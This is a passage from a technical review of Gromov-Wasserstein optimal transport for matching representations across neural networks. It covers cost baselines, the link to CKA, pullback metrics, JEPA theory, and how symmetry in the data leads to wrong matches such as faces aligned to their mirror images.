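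The 5,000 nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues used form about 12.5 million pairs, so 4% is about half a million. These errors may be concentrated on a few nouns. The cost would be 0.01 if about 100 nouns had every one of their distances wrong by 0.5 and the distances among the other 4,900 were exactly right. If the names of poisons were among those 100, a researcher studying how a model represents poisons could see a low average even though every distance involving them was wrong.

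Nearest neighbours can change at a much lower value of the GW objective. Suppose a noun's two closest neighbours are at distances of 0.10 and 0.12. Errors of just over 0.01 can reverse their order, and errors of that size on every pair in the vocabulary would give a GW objective of only about 0.0001.

The cost is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Doubling all the distances in both views quadruples it without changing the quality of the match. Some spaces also give a low cost even under an uninformative plan. Mémoli derives a formula for the cost between two sets in which every two points are exactly 1 apart. For two such sets of 200 equally weighted points, the plan that spreads each point's weight evenly over the other set has a cost of 0.00995. A cost below 0.01 can therefore come from a plan that contains no information about which points correspond. In the three-point example,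 the evenly spread plan has a cost of 8/3, so a cost of 0.01 there would be far below the baseline. Reporting the cost of the evenly spread plan next to that of the computed plan would show this difference.

### Similarities and CKA

One can also write the GW cost in a form that connects it to CKA. Multiplying out the square gives

GW(P) = Σᵢₖ aᵢ aₖ dᵢₖ² + Σⱼₗ bⱼ bₗ d′ⱼₗ² − 2 Σᵢⱼₖₗ dᵢₖ d′ⱼₗ Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ.

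The marginals fix the first two sums, so only the last depends on the plan. Minimising the GW cost therefore means maximising tr(D P D′ Pᵀ), where D and D′ are the two distance tables and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. This expression is large when the plan matches long distances with long ones and short distances with short ones.

Tables of similarities can take the place of D and D′. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, use the dot products between points in each view, K and K′, and look for the plan that maximises

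tr(K P K′ Pᵀ).

This is the kernel form of the GW problem. CKA starts from the same tables. For items with a known pairing, one first subtracts the mean from each view and computes the centred tables K̄ and K̄′. The score is then

CKA = tr(K̄ K̄′) / (‖K̄‖ ‖K̄′‖),

where ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With dot products as the similarity, CKA lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the two tables are proportional.

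If the pairing is unknown, one can look for the ordering of the second view that gives the highest CKA. Reordering only rearranges the entries of K̄′, so the denominator stays the same. The numerator becomes tr(K̄ Π K̄′ Πᵀ), where the table Π records the one-to-one match. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that maximising CKA over one-to-one matches is the kernel form of the GW problem on centred tables, restricted to such matches. If the tables are not centred, the equivalence needs an extra term that depends on their row sums. Schnaus and colleagues use the result to match cluster centres in GeoWarP, their method for aligning separately trained encoders.

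The table below gives both measures for all six one-to-one matches in the three-point example.

| Partners of 0, 1 and 3 | GW cost | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 4/9 | 0.86 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 4/9 | 0.62 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 4/3 | 0.25 |
| 2, 0, 3 | 4/3 | 0.25 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 16/9 | 0.02 |

The reverse match is best by both measures, but the rankings of the other matches differ, since the second and third rows have the same GW cost but clearly different CKA scores. On other data, the distance form and the kernel form can also give different best matches.

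Researchers normally compute CKA for a pairing they already know, not to search for one. If the true pairing here is "cat" with "cat", "dog" with "dog" and "car" with "car", its CKA is 0.86, which most people would call high. A search without labels would still return the reverse match, which scores 1. A high CKA on paired data therefore does not guarantee that the pairing can be recovered from the geometry, because the true pairing must also score higher than every alternative.

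### Adding a direct cost

Sometimes a researcher does have some information about which points should go together. Two graphs may have features on their nodes, for example, such as the words in each paper of a citation network. *Fused gromov-wasserstein distance for structured objects* combines the two sources of information. Ordinary transport uses the features and ignores the relations between points, while GW transport does the reverse. Fused GW minimises a weighted sum of both costs:

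α Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + (1 − α) GW(P).

Here Cᵢⱼ is the direct cost of matching i to j, and α ranges from 0 (pure GW) to 1 (ordinary transport).

The direct cost can break ties between matches that distances cannot tell apart. It can also correct a wrong match, or spoil a right one. In the three-point example, let the direct cost be the squared difference between positions. Matching in order then has an average direct cost of 1/3, against 19/3 for the reverse match. The fused costs are

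- in order: α/3 + 4(1 − α)/9
- in reverse: 19α/3.

Matching in order has a lower cost than matching in reverse once α, the weight on the direct cost, exceeds 2/29, or about 7%, and no other match ever has a lower cost than both. If the second view is a mirror image of the first and the reverse match is correct, a weight above this threshold selects the wrong match. But if the labels "cat", "dog" and "car" are in the same order in both views, it selects the correct match, which pure GW misses. The researcher can't tell from the fused cost which of these situations applies.

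The threshold also depends on the units. Dividing all the direct costs by nine, so that the largest is 1, raises the threshold from 7% to 40%. So a value of α that works well on one dataset may give the direct cost far more or far less influence on another.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested alignment when features are not comparable in *Robust Attributed Graph Alignment via Joint Structure Learning and Optimal Transport*. They copied Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, moved a quarter of the copy's links at random, and then shuffled the order of some of its feature columns. WAlign, which compares learned node features across the two graphs, lost much of its accuracy. Pure GW matching on the links was unaffected because it does not use the features. In a separate test that moved increasing numbers of links but left the features unchanged, GW was more vulnerable than WAlign.

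The neurons of two separately trained networks have no shared order, like feature columns that have been shuffled, but fused GW would still include a direct cost that compared them by index. Tang and colleagues propose using the features only within each graph, by computing the similarity between every two nodes' features, which does not change when the columns are reordered. Their method, SLOTAlign, combines these similarities with the links into one table per graph, and learns the proportions of the mixture while it searches for the transport plan. They prove that shuffling the feature columns of either graph does not change the result.

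### Training representations to reproduce a plan

The methods so far take the representations as given and find a plan. *HGOT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a plan between two graphs, then trains a neural network to produce representations that lead to the same plan.

HGOT works on graphs with several types of nodes and links, such as a network of papers, authors and subjects. From one such graph it derives several simpler graphs, each of which links nodes through one kind of path. Two papers might have a link in one of them because they share an author, and in another because they share a subject. HGOT also builds a combined graph, in which two nodes have a link if any of the simpler graphs links them. Training then takes three steps for each simpler graph:

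1. HGOT computes a fused GW plan between the simpler graph and the combined one, using the nodes' features and links. (Its GW term takes the absolute difference between links where the formula above takes the square.)
2. It computes an ordinary transport plan between the representations that the network currently gives to the nodes of the two graphs.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two plans. A second penalty reduces the difference between the costs behind them.

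No step requires labelled nodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the representations by using them to classify nodes in four public datasets. HGOT scored highest on all four, beating the best competitor by about two to three percentage points on micro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy. (The abstract mentions an average improvement of more than 6%, but the gaps to the best competitor are smaller.) A version that compared the plans' total costs instead of the plans themselves did worst of the three reduced versions they tested, which suggests that the plan contains useful information that the total cost does not.

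But that information seems to come from the features. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the weight of the direct cost, HGOT did very well with a plan computed from features alone. Adding the links fell short of the best result, and a plan from links alone did poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that one can leave out some of the links.

One possible explanation is that the correct match is already known. The simpler graph and the combined graph have the same nodes, and the published description suggests that the direct cost compares the same features in both. If so, a transport plan based on features alone can match every node to itself at zero cost. Training the network to reproduce this plan would teach it to give each node similar representations in the two graphs. That is a sensible goal, but it does not require GW transport.

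HGOT's results therefore provide little evidence about whether GW finds correct matches between views with no common features. The trained representations cannot be used to check the plan either, because they would agree with it even if it were wrong. Testing the plan requires evidence that was not used in training, such as known pairs that the researchers held back.

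## Choosing the distance inside each space

GW transport needs no distance between two views, but it assumes that the distances inside them agree. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "car" in one model, it should be closer to "dog" in the other too, and by about the same amount. Most training methods do not guarantee this, because they score only the network's output.

### Stretching a representation without changing the output

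Suppose one layer of a network represents each of three words with two numbers, with "cat" at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 2). A stretched copy of the network multiplies the first number by five in this layer and divides it by five in the next. The copy gives the same answer to every input, but "dog" is now at (5, 0).

| Distance between | Original network | Stretched network |
|---|---|---|
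| "cat" and "dog" | 1 | 5 |
| "cat" and "car" | 2 | 2 |
| "dog" and "car" | 2.24 | 5.39 |

The true match has a GW cost of 5.8. Matching "dog" to "car" and "car" to "dog" lowers the cost to 4.4, the minimum. A perfect solver would therefore return the wrong match for two networks that behave identically. Rescaling one view as a whole would not help, because the stretch has changed the order of the distances.

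A network can also bend its representation if a later layer undoes the bend, though trained networks may not use all of this freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses networks with two linear layers and shows that two of them can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, or dissimilar functions with similar representations. Networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom. Training may therefore make the distances inside two models more similar, but a user of GW has to check that it did.

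### What each distance ignores

Every distance stays the same under some changes to a representation. Two models can differ in those ways without affecting the match. Any other difference between them can raise the GW cost of the true match.

| Distance between two points | Unaffected by | Affected by |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean: the length of the straight line | shifts, rotations, reflections | stretching, bending |
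| Cosine: based on the angle between them, seen from the origin | rotations, reflections, changes in the length of any vector | shifts, uneven stretching |
| Shortest-path: the shortest route through a graph that links near neighbours | bending without stretching (approximately) | stretching, false links |
| Diffusion: how differently random walks from the two points spread over such a graph | bending without stretching (approximately) | stretching, the density of points, the length of the walk |

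If a row of points lies along a half-circle of radius 1, its two ends are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the curve. If another model straightens the curve, the Euclidean distance between the ends rises to about 3.14, but the shortest-path distance stays the same. A single false link across the half-circle would make the shortest path too short, but it would affect a diffusion distance less, because a diffusion distance averages over many routes.

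Graph distances still depend on a simpler distance to decide which points are neighbours. In the three-word example, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in the original network and "car" in the stretched one, so the two graphs could have different edges.

A useful distance ignores only what can vary freely between the models, because ignoring more can remove the information needed to match their points. For example, if every two points were 1 apart, the distances in any two models would agree perfectly but carry no information about which points correspond.

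### Measuring distances in the data

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the distance between two points in a representation space by how much the data change along the path between them. For an image model, this is how much the decoded image changes. The theory relies on two hypotheses.

The metric manifold hypothesis assumes that the data lie near a manifold M, a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions below that of the data space. M must be connected and compact, which keeps distances finite, and the data must cover all of it with a smooth, positive density. Any noise must be small enough that the nearest point on M to each observation is the one it came from. The distance between two points of M is the length of the shortest path within M.

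The model coordinates hypothesis assumes that each model has a smooth one-to-one function f, with a smooth inverse, from its representations onto M. Each point of M then has exactly one representation, and nearby representations belong to nearby data. The function can come from a decoder, which turns representations back into data, or from inverting an encoder.

Under these hypotheses, two models a and b are two coordinate systems for one surface, like two maps of the same country. The alignment map sends each item's representation in model a to the same item's representation in model b:

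A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a.

Syrota and colleagues prove that A preserves distances d_a and d_b exactly when the two models agree on how far apart any two data points are. In symbols,

d_a(f_a⁻¹(x), f_a⁻¹(y)) = d_b(f_b⁻¹(x), f_b⁻¹(y)) for all x and y in M.

The proof is a substitution, since A sends f_a⁻¹(x) to f_b⁻¹(x). The result makes GW's hidden assumption explicit. Euclidean distances meet the condition only if A is a rigid motion, and cosine distances between representations on a sphere meet it only if A is a rotation or reflection about the origin.

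The pullback metric meets the condition for any two models that satisfy the hypotheses. Let J_a be the Jacobian of f_a at some point, which is the table of how fast each data coordinate changes with each coordinate of the representation. A small step u changes the decoded data by about J_a u. The squared length of this change is

uᵀ G_a u, where G_a = J_aᵀ J_a.

G_a is the pullback metric. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two representations is the length of the shortest path between them.

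To see why the two models agree, note that decoding z with model a gives the same data as decoding A(z) with model b. The chain rule then gives J_b J_A = J_a, where J_A is the Jacobian of A. Therefore

J_Aᵀ G_b J_A = (J_b J_A)ᵀ (J_b J_A) = J_aᵀ J_a = G_a.

Each small step in model a has the same length as its image in model b, so the same is true of paths, including shortest paths. The GW objective is then zero for the true match, though it may also be zero for other matches if the data are symmetric.

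In the three-word example, the original coordinates can serve as the data. Decoding from the stretched network divides the first coordinate by five, so G has 1/25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The step from "cat" to "dog" is (5, 0), and its pullback length is √(25/25) = 1, as in the original network. The other two distances also return to their original values.

The researcher still has to choose a distance, but now chooses it for the data. Syrota and colleagues use Euclidean distance between pixels for images, so a slightly shifted picture can be far from the original. This does not harm the match as long as both models use the same distance. However, a text model and an image model decode into different spaces, which may not share a distance.

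Many models also have no decoder. In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) train a small network on top of such a model, either a classifier or a network that learns to tell individual images apart, and pull back a distance from its output. Differences between images that don't change this output don't add to the distance. If a classifier gives every picture of a dog the same scores, the distances between those pictures may be nearly zero.

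### Tests on images and lung cells

Syrota and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on the MNIST digits and the FashionMNIST pictures of clothes. Each model compressed an image into a representation of 16 numbers, then decoded those numbers back into an image. Some models used a Gaussian prior, which pushes the cloud of representations towards a single round shape, and others used a VampPrior, a mixture that the model learns. All models for a given dataset used the same training images.

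Finding the shortest path for every pair of images would take too long, so the researchers used the pullback metric to measure the lengths of straight lines in the representation space. They averaged this metric over eight decoders per model. Decoders tend to disagree away from the data, and this disagreement makes paths through those regions longer. In a check on FashionMNIST, the straight lines were longer than the shortest paths by a median of 12 to 16%, but the rank correlation between the two lengths was at least 0.97.

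The table gives results for pairs of models with different priors. The correlations and neighbours come from images that both models encoded. For retrieval, the researchers fitted each unpaired method on 3,000 images per model, with no images shared between the two models. They then counted how often the method ranked an image's true partner first among 10,000 test images.

| Models with different priors | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
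|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the models' pullback distances | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Correlation between their Euclidean distances | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Same nearest neighbour by pullback distance | 84–86% | 79–81% |
| Same nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance | 43–44% | 31–33% |
| Retrieval, NGMA with pullback distances | 0.955 | 0.871 |
| Retrieval, NGMA with Euclidean distances | 0.026 | 0.051 |
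| Retrieval, best unpaired baseline | 0.571 | 0.065 |
| Retrieval, rigid map fitted on true pairs | 0.512 | 0.071 |

NGMA, the researchers' own method, computes a transport plan from the internal distances and then fits a smooth map to it. The best unpaired baseline on both datasets, from Schnaus and colleagues, fits a rotation. On FashionMNIST, even a rigid map fitted on the true pairs matches only 7% of the pairs correctly, so the baseline fails mainly because no rotation relates the two models well.

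The pullback metric also helps NGMA fit its smooth map, so the gap between the two NGMA rows does not come from the transport plan alone. With Euclidean distances for the plan and the pullback metric for the map, retrieval was 0.146 on MNIST and 0.643 on FashionMNIST. These scores varied widely between runs.

The choice matters much less for models trained similarly. For two MNIST models with Gaussian priors, the plan from Euclidean distances scored 0.972 on retrieval and the plan from pullback distances scored 0.967. A researcher with some known pairs can check which case applies by correlating the two models' distances on those pairs before running GW.

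In the experiment on lung cells, the two models in each pair were trained on different cells. Each model compressed the activity of 3,000 genes in a cell into 20 numbers. Gene activity is recorded as counts, so the researchers replaced Euclidean distance in the data with a Fisher metric, which measures how much the predicted distribution of counts changes. With 19,600 training cells per model, NGMA ranked the true partner first for 38% of 10,000 held-out cells, compared with 13% for the best baseline and 5% for NGMA with Euclidean distances. The closest match had the right cell type for 93% of the cells.

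A map fitted on the true pairs reached 62%, so the models only partly determine which cell is which. Decoder quality also mattered, since NGMA fell to 29% when it used one decoder instead of eight. The random split gave both models cells from the same four donors, which makes the task easier than aligning models from separate laboratories.

In all these tests, both models decode into the same data space, so a researcher who had both models could decode with one and encode with the other, without transport. Syrota and colleagues make the same point about the cells, where true pairs are not scarce. Their experiments show that internal distances can contain enough information to find the match. GW would be needed in practice if, for example, the owners of two models were willing to share distances but not the models or the data.

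### When training fixes the distances

Some training objectives leave a model less freedom to stretch its representation. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that, as models grow, those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. A JEPA is trained to give similar representations to the two members of a positive pair, such as two captions of one photograph. A second term in the objective prevents it from giving every input the same representation.

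The theorem is about a world with a finite number of states, which each model observes in its own form, such as images or text. It assumes that

- every observation determines the state of the world,
- the positive pairs of all models link the same states equally often, and
- the objective has only one best solution, apart from rotations and reflections.

The models then learn the same representation up to a rotation or reflection, even if none is trained on another's data. This follows because each observation determines the state, so the models are solving the same problem in different coordinates, and that problem has only one solution up to those transformations. Rotations and reflections leave Euclidean distances unchanged, so GW can use those distances without a decoder.

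Balestriero and LeCun prove the uniqueness condition for JEPAs with whitening, which forces the representation's coordinates to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Such a model learns the leading eigenvectors of a graph that links states in proportion to how often they form positive pairs. For a representation with k coordinates, the solution is unique when the k-th nontrivial eigenvalue is larger than the next.

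A ring of four equally likely scenes shows why this gap matters. Suppose each scene forms positive pairs equally often with its two neighbours. The eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the first is the trivial one. With two coordinates, every optimal model places the scenes at the corners of a square, so the distances are the same in all of them. With one coordinate, the tied eigenvectors allow different optimal solutions. One optimal model may put scenes 1 and 3 at opposite ends and scenes 2 and 4 at the same point, while another does the reverse, so their distances differ.

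Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that the gap disappears in the seemingly ideal case where both members of every positive pair show exactly the same state. The graph then has no links between different states, and all its eigenvalues are tied. Any whitened representation is therefore optimal, and two models can learn entirely unrelated ones. The theorem also allows pairs of different but related states, which can produce a gap, but Li notes that the experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions because a caption describes only part of a photograph.

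The experiments also replace whitening with a term that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Balestriero and LeCun assume uniqueness under this term without proving it. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs cases where uniqueness fails for objectives of this kind. In one case, every optimal model retains irrelevant variation between observations of the same scene, and no rotation removes the resulting mismatch.

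In practice, the agreement is partial. On captioned photographs from Flickr, the correlation between image and text representations after the best rotation was 0.70 along the leading direction of the text representations and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th. The best text JEPA shared 18% of its ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, a widely used image model, while the best language model in the comparison shared 15%. Even at 18%, the two spaces are far from having a common metric. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, so the theorem would not predict exact agreement.

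### Limits for large language models

Next-token prediction, the usual training objective of language models, gives a weaker guarantee. Balestriero and LeCun show that even under ideal conditions, this objective determines the hidden states only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch them as in the example with three words. A language model therefore needs some other distance, but the assumptions behind the pullback metric are hard to meet.

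Prompts are sequences of separate symbols, so they do not form a smooth surface in any obvious way. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests on the input vectors that represent single tokens. In all four language models tested, some tokens had neighbourhoods that did not look like a smooth surface. These tests covered only input vectors, so they do not settle whether hidden states in later layers lie near a smooth surface.

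*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token, so the map from prompts to these states is almost surely one-to-one. But two prompts with very different meanings could still have almost the same hidden state, and the theorem doesn't provide a smooth inverse or a distance between prompts.

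The model's predictions can take the place of a decoder. Let p be the list of next-token probabilities and J the Jacobian of the final scores, before their conversion into probabilities, with respect to the hidden state. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses the pullback of the Fisher metric,

G = Jᵀ F J, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

A small change δ to the hidden state changes the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½ δᵀ G δ. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this approximation in 99 settings across 11 models and found a median ratio of measured to predicted change of 1.000.

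Some changes to a hidden state may not affect the next-token predictions. G gives these changes a length of zero, so the distance between different hidden states can be zero. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by requiring that every direction along the surface of hidden states changes the predictions. Without that condition, two prompts that both lead to "Paris" may be almost indistinguishable under G, even if one is about a capital city and the other about the Eiffel Tower.

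Distances based on predictions agree better across models. For ten language models, Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by the distance between their next-token distributions, and the average rank correlation between models was 0.88. It was 0.62 for Euclidean distances between middle-layer activations. GW uses the sizes of distances as well as their order, so a high rank correlation does not guarantee a correct match. The 0.88 also comes from comparing predictions directly, whereas the pullback distance follows a path through the hidden states.

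Measuring such paths takes a lot of computation. At 32 steps per pair, as in the image experiments, the 12.5 million noun pairs from Schiekiera and colleagues would take about 400 million passes through the model's later layers. Many points on a straight line between two hidden states may also be states that no text produces.

The width of the hidden states is a smaller obstacle. The theory allows two models to have different numbers of coordinates if their representations lie on surfaces of the same dimension, but NGMA requires equal numbers and was tested only on such cases. Weights are harder to handle. The pullback argument provides no distance between attention heads, because a head is part of the model and does not represent a data point.

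## Symmetry and whether the correct match is unique

When the distance between every two items is the same in both models, the true match has a GW objective of zero. Other matches may also have an objective of zero, so GW can still return a wrong match.

Suppose one view has three equally weighted points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the second view is an identical copy. Matching each point to its own copy preserves all three distances, and so does reversing the line, which swaps 0 and 2. The other four one-to-one matches cost 4/9 each. A perfect solver may therefore return either the identity or the reversal, and only the middle point is certain to get the right partner. In an equilateral triangle, all the points are equally far apart, so all six one-to-one matches cost zero and no point is certain to get the right partner.

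Averaging the tied matches does not help, because a plan that splits a point's weight among several points cannot have zero cost. On the line, a plan that puts half its weight on the identity and half on the reversal has a cost of 8/9, twice that of any of the four inferior matches. Averaging the plans from several runs can therefore give a worse plan than any single run.

Unequal weights can break a tie. Suppose the points at 0, 1 and 2 have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in both views. The reversal would match a point of weight 1/2 to one of weight 1/6, which violates the marginal constraints, so only the identity has zero transport cost.

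A symmetry is a rearrangement of a space's points that changes none of its distances or weights. Every space has at least one, the identity, which leaves every point in place. With equal weights, the line has two symmetries and the triangle has six, and each has as many zero-cost matches as symmetries.

### The identifiability theorem

Syrota and colleagues prove the general rule for two models that satisfy their two hypotheses, using distances from the pullback metric. They call the alignment map identifiable if it is the only isomorphism between the two representation spaces. They show that the map is identifiable if and only if the identity is the only symmetry of the data. A symmetry here is a one-to-one map S from the data manifold M onto itself that preserves distances and the data distribution.

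More precisely, the isomorphisms from model a to model b are exactly the maps

T = f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f_a, where S is a symmetry of the data.

In T, f_a first turns a representation in model a into a data point, S then moves that point to its symmetric counterpart, and f_b⁻¹ gives the counterpart's representation in model b. If S is the identity, T is the alignment map A.

For the first direction of the proof, let S be a symmetry. Each of the three maps preserves distances and carries one distribution onto the next, so T does too. If S moves any point, T differs from A and is therefore a wrong match with zero cost.

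Conversely, let T be any isomorphism from model a to model b. The composition A⁻¹∘T maps the space of model a to itself and preserves its distances and distribution, so it is a symmetry of that space and corresponds under f_a to a symmetry of the data. If the data's only symmetry is the identity, then A⁻¹∘T is also the identity, and T equals A.

Syrota and colleagues also show that the plan A defines is the only optimal GW plan in this case. The condition concerns the data, not the models, so a larger network or longer training cannot make a symmetric case identifiable. It also applies to whole distributions rather than samples. If both models encode exactly the same items, a random sample almost surely has no symmetry, so GW can recover the match even when the distribution is symmetric.

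### One, two and three bumps on a sphere

Syrota and colleagues illustrate the theorem with data on the surface of a ball. They choose the two models so that a known rotation R, the alignment map, takes each representation in model a to its counterpart in model b. They start with uniformly distributed data and add bumps, each of which makes points more common in one area.

| Distribution of the data | Symmetries that remain |
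|---|---|
| Uniform | all rotations about the centre, and all reflections combined with them |
| One bump | rotations about the axis through the bump, and reflections in planes that contain this axis |
| A second, smaller bump off that axis | the identity and one reflection, in the plane through the centre and both bumps |
| A third, even smaller bump off that plane | the identity |

The bumps have different sizes so that no symmetry can exchange them. With three bumps, the researchers estimated R to within 5° from independent samples. For the uniform distribution and one bump, the error stayed large however many points they used.

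A small change to a density can break an exact symmetry. The density ρ, which measures how common the data are around each point, has the symmetry S only if ρ(S(x)) = ρ(x) at every point x. Adding a small bump at a point that S moves, without a matching bump at its image, breaks this equation. Syrota and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes can remove every symmetry except the identity from a smooth, positive density on any manifold that satisfies their hypothesis.

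They also prove that a small enough change to an asymmetric density cannot create a symmetry. On the sphere with three bumps, any large rotation changes the density by at least a fixed amount somewhere. A small rotation changes it at a rate that depends on the density's slope, and this rate is always nonzero at some point. A small enough change to the density cannot cancel either effect.

The asymmetric densities form an open and dense set. This is weaker than saying that almost every density is asymmetric. Syrota and colleagues do not make that stronger claim because it would require assigning probabilities to sets of densities, and there is no standard way to do that.

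The theorem also covers densities that are very nearly symmetric, such as one whose third bump is too small to notice. The reflected match would then have an objective value of almost zero. Even with the clearly visible bumps in the experiment, GW alone ended more than 90° from R in 4 to 8 of 10 runs at every number of points up to 256.

### Training that makes representations symmetric

Contrastive training is a common way to train encoders. It gives similar representations to two versions of one item, such as two crops of a photograph, and pushes the representations of different items apart. The representations usually have length one, so they lie on a sphere. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) proves that, as the number of items to push apart grows, the objective favours spreading representations uniformly over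 the sphere.

Contrastive training can make the ordinary distances in two models agree, which GW needs. But if the representations are exactly uniform on the sphere, every rotation and reflection preserves their distances and distribution, so the alignment map A followed by any rotation fits the GW objective as well as A does. The Gaussian term that Balestriero and LeCun use in their JEPAs has the same problem, because it favours a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction.

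Trained models do not reach this ideal. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) reviews evidence that CLIP models, which are trained contrastively on images and captions, place images and texts in separate regions of the sphere and distribute common and rare concepts differently. These irregularities could help identify a match. Training also favoured a round cloud in the MNIST autoencoders with Gaussian priors, yet Euclidean distances were enough to align them well.

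In theory, the pullback metric avoids this difficulty because it measures distances in the data, so its symmetries are those of the data, however training shapes the representations.

### Symmetric inputs and disagreeing distances

Symmetry can also make distances differ between two equally capable networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study networks whose inputs are directions on a circle. In their simplest case, four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart, and each responds to half of the circle. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not affect what the network can compute, because a linear readout can recover the input at any φ.

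The angle does affect the geometry. For four inputs 90° apart, the dot product between the representations of two neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ. At φ = 0 it is zero, and all four representations are √2 apart. At φ = 45° it is 1/2, so neighbours are 1 apart while opposite inputs are still √2 apart. All 24 one-to-one matches between these two networks have the same GW cost, about 0.086, so the cost does not distinguish the true match from the other 23.

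Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that this freedom disappears if the task breaks the symmetry, for example because horizontal and vertical have a special meaning. The value of φ then affects how well the network performs.

### Faces matched to their mirror images

In practice, the main danger is near-symmetry. For example, flipping photographs of faces from left to right rearranges the pixels of each in the same way, so the Euclidean distance between any two photographs stays the same. A face and its mirror image are also about equally likely to occur, so the flip is almost a symmetry of the data.

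Syrota and colleagues saw the effect on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They trained autoencoders that compress each image into 32 numbers, then aligned each of seven pairs of models five times. Each run used different random samples of 7,500 images per model, with no images shared between the two samples. A run counted as a success if the true partner ranked first for at least 30% of the test images. NGMA succeeded in 28 of the 35 runs and GW alone in 25.

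To find out what had happened in the failed runs, the researchers flipped every test image and encoded the flipped images with both models. They measured how often each alignment matched a face to itself and how often it matched a face to its mirror image. The table combines runs with NGMA and with GW alone. It also includes a digit dataset and a clothing dataset as controls, because most digits are not mirror-symmetric but many clothes are.

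| Runs | True partner ranked first | Mirror image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, failed | 0.05–0.11 | 0.87–0.99 |
| CelebA, successful | 0.95–0.99 | 0.06–0.11 |
| MNIST control | 0.87–0.92 | below 0.01 |
| FashionMNIST control | 0.60–0.76 | 0.16–0.21 |

The failed runs had aligned the representations accurately, but to the wrong target. The models represent a face and its mirror image differently. Among all the flipped images, a face's own mirror image was the nearest for only 10 to 12% of faces. NGMA's average retrieval of about 0.8 on CelebA is misleading because each run matched either nearly all the faces correctly or only about a tenth of them.

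The GW cost did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. For GW alone, it ranged from 0.0103 to 0.0108 in failed runs and from 0.0104 to 0.0106 in successful ones, so a researcher who ran the solver many times and kept the lowest-cost plan would have chosen a mirrored one.

If the flip were an exact symmetry, the true and mirrored alignments should turn up equally often. NGMA found the true one four times as often, which suggests that the photographs contain a slight asymmetry that the solver can use. Comparing the maps from several runs could reveal the two alignments, but not which is correct.

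### Checking the inputs for symmetry

Researchers sometimes build symmetry into an experiment by spacing its inputs evenly. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) examines a published set of nine colours with evenly spaced hues. If colours lie on a circle by hue, the set has 18 symmetries, nine rotations and nine reflections.

Solvers often start from several random plans and keep the best result. Xu and Kanan varied the number of starts from 5 to 320:

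- For a simulated ring of nine evenly spaced points, the average error barely changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. In 300 repetitions, every solution was one of the ring's symmetries, with zero cost.
- For nine irregularly placed points, the solver found the true match with any number of starts.
- For people's judgements of how similar the nine colours look, exact recovery rose from 62% to 100%.

The correct match could be recovered from the judgements because people do not perceive the nine hues as evenly spaced. Running the solver from more starting points can help if it stops at a poor plan, but it cannot help when the wrong matches are as good as the right one.

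Near-symmetries also differ in how much harm they do. Confusing two nearly identical shades of red does little damage, whereas rotating the colour circle can match red to green. Checking only for the wrong match that changes the distances least can therefore be misleading. By that check, a set of 93 colours looks worse than the nine-colour ring, because it contains near-duplicates that can be swapped with almost no change in the distances.

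Xu and Kanan instead look for the lowest-cost match among those that move at least half the items by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. The cost of this match, the "catastrophic cost", is zero for the nine-colour ring, for twelve evenly spaced orientations, and for a 5 × 5 grid of inputs that vary in two properties. It is 0.33 for the 93 colours and 0.224 for a set of 200 everyday objects, so irregular sets of meaningful items may be safer than evenly spaced ones.

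Xu and Kanan tested the measure on 93 representations from 12 vision models. They split each representation's units into two halves and aligned the halves with each other, so they knew the correct match. With the published ring of colours, 75% of the alignments were catastrophically wrong, compared with 15% for a random set of nine colours and 2% for a set they had chosen for its high catastrophic cost without using the models.

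A catastrophic cost of zero proves that the match is not unique, but a positive value does not prove that it is unique, because the search covers only some of the possible matches. A random search would almost certainly miss the symmetry that sends each of the 12 corners of an icosahedron to the opposite corner, so researchers have to supply such candidates themselves.

### Information that breaks a tie

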